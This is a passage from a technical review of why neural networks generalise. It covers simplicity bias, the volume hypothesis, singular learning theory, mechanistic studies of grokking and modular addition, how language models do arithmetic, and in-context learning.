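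Information theory explains why no function can be both common and complicated. One can describe a function f by describing the network and the way of drawing its weights, and then picking out f with a code that gives shorter names to more probable functions. A function with probability P(f) gets a name of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Hence

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c

where c is the length of the description of the network. Turned around, this says that P(f) is at most 2^(c − K(f)). For 128-bit strings, c could easily exceed 128 bits, and then the inequality says nothing. The evidence for such a small network is therefore the experiment, not the theorem.

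The inequality keeps complicated functions rare, but it allows a simple function to be rare too. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the theory shows what form a bias would take if networks had one, but doesn't prove that they do.

### How strong the bias has to be

There are exponentially more complicated functions than simple ones, so a mild preference for simplicity isn't enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple function. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this. About 2ᴷ functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the network is about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20.

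To test whether the bias causes good generalisation, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from bell curves of different widths. They used ten-layer networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh. Wide curves make such networks chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At width 1, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat. At width 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complicated functions were more likely overall because there are so many of them.

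Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the test half. Networks that started at width 1 generalised much better than those that started at width 8 when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated.

The starting weights also affect gradient descent itself, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the initial bias is responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome without training. They combined the probability that a random network has a given complexity with the probability that a function of that complexity fits the data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.1%. The predictions were close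 to the complexities that gradient descent produced. A wider spread of starting weights also hurt generalisation on two standard image data sets, but these were too large for the full calculation.

### Guess-and-check against gradient descent

If random networks already favour good functions, gradient descent may matter mainly because it is fast. Suppose a learner draws random weights until the network fits the training data, and each draw has probability p of producing the target function. The learner needs at most about 1/p draws on average, and behaves roughly as if it were choosing from a class of 1/p functions. If p is one in a million, then by the formula for finite classes the learner needs about 1,800 examples to reach 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

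Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried this guess-and-check method on real images in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They used a small network with more than 10,000 parameters, two categories of image, and between 2 and 32 training images. The network could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, but randomly drawn networks that fitted the training images did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent.

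That result depends on comparing networks with the same training loss, after rescaling their weights. Most random draws that fitted the training data had a fairly high loss, and without this adjustment gradient descent did much better than random sampling. Part of what gradient descent contributes is therefore reaching a low loss.

Later results are mixed. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024) found that guess-and-check generalised worse than gradient descent, and attributed the earlier finding to the choice of starting weights and loss scaling. In their experiments, widening the network improved generalisation with gradient descent but not with guess-and-check. Entao Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of parameter space different solutions occupy when there are many training examples. In many of the models, the typical solution generalised at least as well as the one gradient descent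 found.

Yotam Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied the question mathematically for matrix factorisation, in which a model represents a table of numbers as a product of several matrices and has to infer the whole table from partial information. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and that in some cases it does worse than gradient descent. Multiplying more matrices, which corresponds to a deeper network, makes guess-and-check generalise better.

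Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict between the experiments. Guessing becomes impractical beyond a few dozen images, so they used a method from statistical physics. All weights were 1 or −1, and their basic network had 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. The method flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how many settings have each combination. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

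These are the results for the basic network on two image sets, handwritten digits and clothing. "Typical" means the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit the training images.

| Training images | Digits, typical | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
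| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing scores 10%, so the class itself supplies much of the bias. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that gradient descent's lead over the typical solution shrinks with more data, from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on digits. Measured by relative error, however, its advantage on digits grew. It made 58% as many errors as the typical solution with 30 images and 46% as many with 600. On clothing, the figure rose from 60% to 72%, so its advantage shrank. Gradient descent improves on the typical solution at these sizes, but 600 images are too few to show whether that advantage eventually disappears.

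### Why simple solutions fill more of parameter space

The main reason is redundancy. If a function needs only 3 of a network's 40 hidden units, the other 37 can have many different weights without affecting the output. Henry and colleagues prove a theorem about transformers based on this idea. Suppose a wide transformer has to learn a function that a narrow one can compute. If the learner may pick any weights that fit the sample, the data it needs grows with the square of the larger width. For guess-and-check, the corresponding term is the product of the two widths. With widths of 1,000 and 10, that is 10,000 instead of a million, ignoring constants.

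The effect appears in a model with two parameters, f(x) = abx, where a and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The target 0 is simpler than the target 0.5x because the model needs no working parts to compute it. The product ab is within 0.01 of 0 for 5.6% of all settings, because only one of a and b has to be small. It is within 0.01 of 0.5 for only 0.7%, because b has to be close to 0.5/a. The simpler function therefore takes up 8 times as much of the parameter space, or 11 times as much at a tolerance of 0.001.

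Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, generalises this calculation. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε falls, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If each of d parameters has to take a precise value, λ is d/2. If parameters can vary without changing the function, λ is smaller and the solution fills more space. The LessWrong post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* concludes that networks with more parameters than data aren't really overparametrised, and that the breadth of the basin around a solution doesn't fully explain why they generalise.

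Watanabe's theory also describes how the preferred solution changes with the data. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, each region of parameter space gets a weight of about

exp(−(nL + λ ln n))

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose a rough solution has λ = 10, while an exact one has λ = 50 and a loss lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the exact solution gains 100 in the exponent from its better fit but loses 368 through its larger λ, so the rough solution wins. With 100,000 examples, it gains 1,000 and loses 461, so the exact solution wins.

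This makes precise how a learner can prefer simple solutions and still move to more complicated ones when the data require it. But the formula holds for Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may never reach the region with the greatest weight. The learning coefficient measures how many ways a particular architecture can implement a function, and nobody has proved that functions with short programs can always be implemented in many ways.

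### Smooth functions and short programs

The architecture affects both the strength and the kind of bias. Damien Teney and colleagues (2024) found that networks with random weights favour functions of a characteristic complexity, which isn't always low. The bias towards simplicity depends on components such as the activation function that returns 0 for negative inputs, layer normalisation, and connections that let a signal skip layers. Other choices produce networks that favour complex functions. Architecture also affects the bias in chaotic tanh networks and in Zhou and colleagues' test, where the transformers that checked all 20 bits favoured a function that is simple in RASP-L over a polynomial of lower degree.

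Parity is simple in the sense that a very short program computes it, but not in the sense of having low average sensitivity. Its average sensitivity is the highest possible, which for seven bits is 7, compared with a mean of 3.5 over all functions.

Some networks cannot compute parity at all, even on two bits. Of the 16 functions of two bits, a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can compute 14, all except parity and its opposite. A uniform draw from the 16 would produce one of these two an eighth of the time, but random weights for this unit never do. Larger networks can represent parity, but random weights don't necessarily produce it often.

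Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability is related to its sensitivity, its Lempel–Ziv complexity and the size of the shortest logical formula for it. These measures mostly agree, so a correlation with any one of them can't establish which kind of simplicity the network is biased towards. Parity has a short program but is highly sensitive to its input, and transformers have trouble with it, which suggests that their bias depends more on sensitivity than on program length. Hahn and Rofin's theorem about sharp minima gives a reason for this. For Furman's hypothesis, this means that a network can be biased towards simplicity without searching for short programs.

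The seven-bit experiments also cannot show whether networks favour general algorithms, because every input has the same length. A rule that works at all lengths and one that stops working after seven bits are the same function on these inputs. To show such a preference, random-weight sampling would have to compare what networks do on longer inputs.

### Can one bias suit most problems?

Goldblum and colleagues base their case for a general-purpose learner partly on the compressibility of real data. They also tested whether the same bias helps across fields. Networks designed for images could compress data sets from seemingly unrelated domains, and language models were more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones, even when their weights were random.

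Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, extended the case in 2025. He argues that a learner should have a flexible hypothesis class and a soft bias, which ranks solutions without ruling any out. With such a bias, extra flexibility does no harm as long as fitting the data rarely requires it. This explains the results with random labels, and Wilson reproduces similar behaviour in simple linear models. For example, suppose a polynomial has more coefficients than there are data points, and its higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the points lie close to a line, the fit stays close to a line, but if the points are random, the polynomial can use the high powers to fit them.

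The best objection is that the simplest solution that fits a hard problem is often the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems such as vision are unlikely to have a trivial solution, because they took evolution millions of years and have occupied engineers for decades. A very simple model that seems to succeed is probably relying on a superficial feature of the data set. The paper recommends a bias against such solutions and uses a small network to detect shortcuts. Zhang's logic puzzles support the objection, because counting the rules in a puzzle is simpler than chaining them.

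Defenders of a general bias can argue that the shortcut would fail on more varied data, and that the simplest remaining solution might then be the right one. This argument works if the data can realistically cover the exceptions to the shortcut. It is less convincing for chains of reasoning, where Zhang and colleagues couldn't remove the countless statistical clues by balancing the data, and for any rule that starts to fail just beyond the length of the longest training example.

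Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it. Switching between programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. This constant hardly matters for a large data set, but it can determine which of two short rules counts as simpler when both fit equally well. For networks, simplicity similarly depends on the architecture and input format. Reversing the answer's digits and marking the columns made addition much easier for Zhou and colleagues' transformers, although the arithmetic was unchanged. The evidence from images and tables therefore supports a bias that is useful for many kinds of natural data, but a general algorithm may be simple in one format and hard to find in another.

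## Algorithms and shortcuts found inside trained networks

Test scores show which answers a network gets right, but not how it computes them. To find out how, researchers can examine every parameter and intermediate result, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They have found genuine algorithms in small networks, as well as mixtures of partial rules and some very messy solutions to simple tasks.

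### Reading a mechanism and checking it

A researcher usually starts by running the network on many inputs and recording the activations, which are the numbers its hidden units produce. Some units follow an obvious pattern, such as switching on when a sum is even. A pattern alone doesn't show how the network gets its answer, because a network can hold information it never uses.

The next step is to interfere with the computation. Ablation sets some activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, to see which answers get worse. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If activations copied from a run on 226 − 68 into a run on 21 + 17 push the network's answer towards 158, they must carry information that the network uses. A stricter test replaces part of the network with the formula that the researcher thinks it computes. If the answers stay the same, the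 formula describes that part well, at least on the inputs tested.

### Generalising long after memorising

In arithmetic modulo P, numbers wrap around at P as hours do on a clock, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition modulo P and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had to learn how the numbers were related from the table alone.

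In one run on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got almost all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect on it. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking. It didn't happen for every operation. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

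### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network like this had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. The network stored a list of 128 adjustable numbers for each symbol. The numbers at any one position in these lists, plotted from symbol 0 to symbol 112, form a curve that Fourier analysis can split into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had notable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those.

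The waves place each number on a circle. For frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/P, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This adds the angles, and full turns drop out, just as modular addition requires. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

S(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

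apart from a weight for each frequency. A cosine is never more than 1, and every term reaches 1 when c is the right answer. For P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
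| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The answer is 2. A single frequency is enough to give it the highest score, but the margin shrinks as P grows. For P = 113, one frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the next-highest answers 0.998. With equal weights, the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) give the right answer a total score of 5 and every other answer at most about 2.6.

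The interventions support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those five cut its loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

This is the clearest evidence for Furman's hypothesis, because gradient descent found the method from training data that contained only sums and answers. But the whole table has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and the network generalised from about 3,830 of them to the rest. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so nobody can give it a longer problem, as they could with the carry rule.

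### Why the network switches methods

Nanda and colleagues followed the five frequencies through training. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised its examples without using these frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, removing them hurt performance on the training data more and more, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. The network was building the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers. The memorised part then faded by about step 14,000, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. As with sparse parities, the sudden improvement followed steady progress.

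Weight decay explains much of the switch. In this experiment it shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step, so a weight that the gradient doesn't maintain falls to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. Once the training loss is close to zero, the gradient is weak, and the decay favours whichever solution gets the same scores from smaller weights. The completed trigonometric method needs less total weight than thousands of memorised pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) bases its explanation on this comparison between the memorising and generalising parts of the network.

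Nanda's networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without weight decay, so other influences must also be able to produce generalisation. They found that noise in training helped, and that weight decay more than halved the data needed. Small weights don't always indicate the right algorithm, though. In Lan and colleagues' counting task, a penalty on large weights favoured the network whose count drifted.

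The delay in grokking does not by itself show that a network has discovered an algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) speeds up generalisation by removing some of the freedom networks use to memorise, for example by making the architecture treat a + b and b + a alike.

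### Other ways to fill in the table

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that small changes in the design led to different algorithms. Nanda's method, which they call the Clock, uses trigonometric identities that require multiplication, which attention can provide. When they fixed attention at a constant, the networks instead averaged the two points on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the midpoint's line. They call this method the Pizza because the lines cut the circle into slices.

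For one frequency, the Pizza score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/P)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. For P = 7 and k = 1, it is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, although both sums equal 2 modulo 7. When the two points are almost opposite, their midpoint is near the centre, where its direction is hard to read. Zhong's network got 32.8% of sums right using one circle and 91.4% using three together, because points that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

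Many networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. The rest also got every held-out pair right, using methods that Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Some of the variety may be superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which is used to recover a number from its remainders.

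Networks that multiply modulo a prime P seemed to use nearly every frequency, and earlier researchers took this for a less intelligible algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the frequencies looked this way because the researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, since the powers run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Multiplying therefore means adding exponents, so 3 × 6 = 3¹ × 3³ = 3⁴ = 4. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few clean frequencies appear, and the network turns out to be adding exponents on a clock. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that, for a network given only arbitrary symbols, multiplication modulo P without 0 is the same problem as addition modulo P − 1.

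Researchers have found related methods in networks trained on other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to operations such as combining permutations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

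### Running a step-by-step machine in parallel

Many algorithms, such as one that computes a running parity, update a state once for each symbol. A transformer with a few layers can't make a hundred such updates one after another. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) investigated what it does instead.

They proved that the updates can run in parallel. Each symbol acts as a function that turns the old state into the new one. A network can combine the functions of neighbouring symbols, then keep combining the results in pairs, which takes 7 rounds for 100 symbols. The number of layers therefore only has to grow like the logarithm of the length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at every length, although the layers may have to get wider. One example is a counter that moves left or right along a row of squares with a wall at each end.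 Its position depends only on which wall it last touched and its net movement since then, which two layers can compute. Other tasks, such as tracking repeated shuffles of five objects, need more layers as the input grows, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than there are steps. "Shortcut" can also mean a rule that fails outside the training data, but an exact solution of this kind never gives a wrong answer. Gradient descent may find solutions that are less exact than the construction.

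In their experiments, transformers with up to 16 layers learned to follow 19 automata on random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new strings, although training was unstable and some runs got worse as they went on. For the counter between two walls, some attention heads found the last contact with each wall, as in the theoretical construction.

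To compute parity, these transformers may count the 1s and look up the answer, as those of Shaw and colleagues do. If so, they should fail on strings with unusual counts, which training hardly covers. A random 100-bit string contains more than 70 ones only about 16 times in a million. The transformers did fail on such strings, and on longer ones. When they wrote out the running state and had a bias towards recent symbols, they made no errors on either kind.

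### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods are harder to work out. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models on short problems such as 226 − 68, in which every number is a single token. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, attention brings the inputs to the last position. About 200 hidden units in each of the later layers, 1.5% of the layer's total, then do most of the computation.

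Many of these units follow simple rules. One switches on for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No unit produces the answer on its own, but together the rules narrow it down quickly. For example, only three numbers between 150 and 180 end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

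When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the units that follow one rule, accuracy on problems the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. They matched 91% of the important units to a rule, but they had written the list of rules after looking at the units, and they counted rough matches.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a more orderly structure in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. These models store a number as a helix, a combination of a straight line and several circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, the one with period 100 gives the last two, and the line distinguishes 83 from 183. Replacing the stored version of a number with the formula for this helix preserved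 about 86% of the effect of the original activations, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the middle layers combine the helices that represent a and b into one that represents a + b, and later layers use it to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models they studied use the Clock algorithm. But they couldn't isolate the algorithm's central step, which combines the two helices, and the helix for a + b had less influence on the answer in the Llama model than in GPT-J.

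Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds numbers using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, while the other finds its last digit exactly, much as a person recalls it from a memorised addition table. Inputs ending in 6 and 9, for instance, promote answers ending in 5. These two limited methods can give an exact result together because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. For 36 + 59, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum, combined with a last digit of 5, gives 95.

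These accounts are partly compatible, because the helix describes how a model stores numbers and the heuristics describe what individual units do with them. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 is using a circle with period 10, and one that responds to a range of results can use the line and the longest circle. The remaining disagreement is about whether the units together carry out one procedure or only add up many loosely related clues. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the same model uses.

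None of the three studies found a method for numbers of any length. An estimate within 5 is easy for two-digit sums, but for fifty-digit sums it would need almost fifty correct digits. Models that split numbers into separate digits may also work differently. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model only on six-digit addition and worked out its algorithms. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the transplanted parts for both operations, so the parts were reusable components and not just answers to particular sums.

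### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without learning the rule that generated its data. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. The transformer predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

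The researchers then trained the model a little further on examples labelled with the force on a planet. If the model had organised its predictions around Newton's law, a small number of examples should have been enough for it to predict forces well. But its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's law. The best-fitting formula also changed from one set of solar systems to another.

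Vafa and colleagues also devised a general version of this test, which they applied to the board game Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model on a few labelled games and examined its predictions for others. If the model relies on the position, it should predict the same label for any two games that reach the same position, whichever random labels are used, and often predict different labels for games that reach different positions. The models did poorly, tending to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is all that predicting the next move requires.

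This test measures how a model extrapolates, so a bad result doesn't prove that its activations lack information about the force. The original task also didn't require a force, since Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict positions. Ellipses are also simple, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't necessarily lead a model to Newton's laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted with up to 20 billion tokens of training data and looks for the explanation in the transformer's inductive biases.

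### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, while the site mutated the networks that produced them. The second had the same arrangement of units, but Kumar and colleagues started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the picture.

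Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so it can be shown as a picture. Left-right symmetry emerges early in the bred network and later layers build on it, whereas none of the trained network's 12 layers before the output is symmetrical. Changing one weight in the bred network might alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, because separate parts of the network handle what should be a single idea and changing one feature disturbs others.

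Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect, so that a rule learned in one context may be missing in another. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three trials. The researchers accept that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the internal structure of these models could still be fractured.

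The skull is weak evidence against gradient descent itself. The network was trained to copy every pixel of one picture, and nothing in that task rewarded it for using the symmetry. Picbreeder's visitors, by contrast, had repeatedly selected networks whose mutations produced interesting new pictures. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training towards a single fixed target, and they expect evolutionary search with such a target to have the same problem.

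Kumar and colleagues tested some other ways of combining the units, and the disorder remained. The trained network could still be orderly in some arrangement that nobody has tried, as the multiplication networks were. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis in terms of cause and effect. Two networks can give the same outputs on all observed data and still make different predictions about what would happen if someone intervened in the system that produced the data.

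### How far inspection can go

Most of the clear results come from tasks with well-understood mathematics and networks small enough to study unit by unit. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to understand a single layer, and Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few of their simplest models. These cases prove that gradient descent can find an algorithm, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because researchers tend to publish the mechanisms they managed to understand. Zhong's figures are valuable because they also include the networks that didn't fit. Even on modular addition, most of the networks that generalised did not have the expected circles.

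Inspecting a network is most informative when it lets researchers predict behaviour on untried inputs, as the counting explanation did for parity. With an exact description, they could also prove that the network is right on every input, as Lan and colleagues did for their small counting networks. But descriptions of trained networks are usually approximate. Nanda's cosine formula, for example, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. That is ample for a table of 12,769 entries, which a computer can check one by one. For inputs of unlimited length, the unexplained part could include an error that grows, like the drift in Lan's trained counter.

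## Whether trained models can learn new tasks

Gradient descent could find a learning algorithm that the finished model runs on the examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. If this in-context learning were general enough, the model could pick up rules that its training data never contained, so training wouldn't have to find every useful algorithm. Small transformers do learn this way within families of artificial tasks, and since late 2024 large models have solved more and more of the puzzles that Chollet designed to require such learning.

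### Fitting a function inside the prompt

A learning algorithm takes a list of examples and a new input, and returns a prediction that should improve as the list grows. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) tested whether gradient descent can train a transformer to do this for linear functions, with the examples given in its prompt.

A linear function is a weighted sum of its inputs, and here the model isn't told the weights. With two weights, a prompt might contain the examples (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2, followed by the new input (2, 1). The weights must be 3 and −2, so the answer is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. Garg and colleagues used 20 weights and drew new ones at random for every prompt, so their transformer couldn't store them in its 9.5 million parameters and had to work them out from the examples each time.

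The trained model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method and the best possible one here, reaches 0 after 20 examples, because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns. Memorising can't explain the model's result, because choosing the best of the 32 million sets of weights used in training for each test prompt would give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well, although choosing the best of those would give an error of about 0.5.

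The model also stayed accurate on queries between a sixteenth of and twice the usual size, and got gradually worse outside that range. Exact least squares works at any scale, so gradient descent had found only a good approximation to it. The same training method worked for harder families of functions. On small decision trees, the transformer beat the usual tree-learning methods, and on small neural networks it matched gradient descent run on the examples in the prompt.

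### How many training tasks it takes

Whether a model memorises its training tasks or learns how to learn depends on how many tasks there are. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) created tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the images with one random matrix and shuffled the labels, so every 3 might be labelled 7. There are about 3.6 million ways to shuffle ten labels, and the model can work out which one applies only from the examples in the prompt.

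With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to recognise which familiar task it was facing, but failed on new ones. Above a threshold of at least 8,192 tasks, a large enough model also learned unseen tasks, including ones made from different images. These are the accuracies on the hundredth image after 99 examples, for models trained only on tasks from MNIST:

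| Source of the test images | Transformer, in context | LSTM, in context | Ordinary gradient descent on the 99 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Guessing scores 10%. Gradient descent found a procedure that learns faster from 99 examples than gradient descent does when given them one at a time. Neither the procedure nor gradient descent did well on the photographs.

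The LSTM did badly because it has to compress all the examples into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at each of them. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of this working memory limits in-context learning more than the number of parameters does. Memory matters just as much for the largest models.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch from memorising to learning as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Storing every task takes a more complex solution as the number of tasks grows, while a general procedure stays about equally complex. The paper's formula predicted transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly without using their parameters. A bias towards simplicity can thus favour the general method, provided the training tasks are varied enough to make a table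 of them complex.

The approach also works on real data. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues published TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables. It fills in a column of a real table by reading the other rows in its prompt. On classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning.

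### Functions outside the training mix

Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as linear functions and sine waves, then tested them on prompts that included kinds of functions absent from training. Given examples from one family in the mixture, the model identified the family and predicted almost as well as a model trained on that family alone. But its predictions were poor when the examples came from a linear function and a sine wave added in roughly equal parts, even though training had included both families. The models also failed on sine waves of much higher frequency than those in training.

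One can think of such a model as an approximate Bayesian learner whose prior is the training mix. A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the examples. If the mix never contains a sum of the two families, such sums have a prior probability of zero, and their probability stays zero however many examples the model sees. The lesson of the no free lunch theorem therefore applies here too. Gradient descent can find a learner, but the training tasks supply much of that learner's inductive bias.

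A possible remedy is to train on a mix that covers every computable pattern. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them on a universal Turing machine for a limited time, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. Shorter programs turn up more often, so with unlimited data and a large enough network, this training would lead to Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. In the experiments, larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to sequences from other sources. Because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, nobody can measure exactly how far these networks are from it.

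Random programs are inefficient training data because a particular program of l bits turns up only about once in 2ˡ draws. A billion draws would include a given 30-bit program about once and a given 100-bit program practically never. To predict the output of longer programs, the network would have to combine pieces it had learned from short ones.

Human text contains fragments of a vast number of tasks, so it is hard to say which tasks it leaves out. Garg and colleagues raised this difficulty about GPT-3. A language model that translates French words after a few examples may have learned the task from the prompt, or it may only have recognised a task it had already learned in training.

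### Puzzles with a new rule each time

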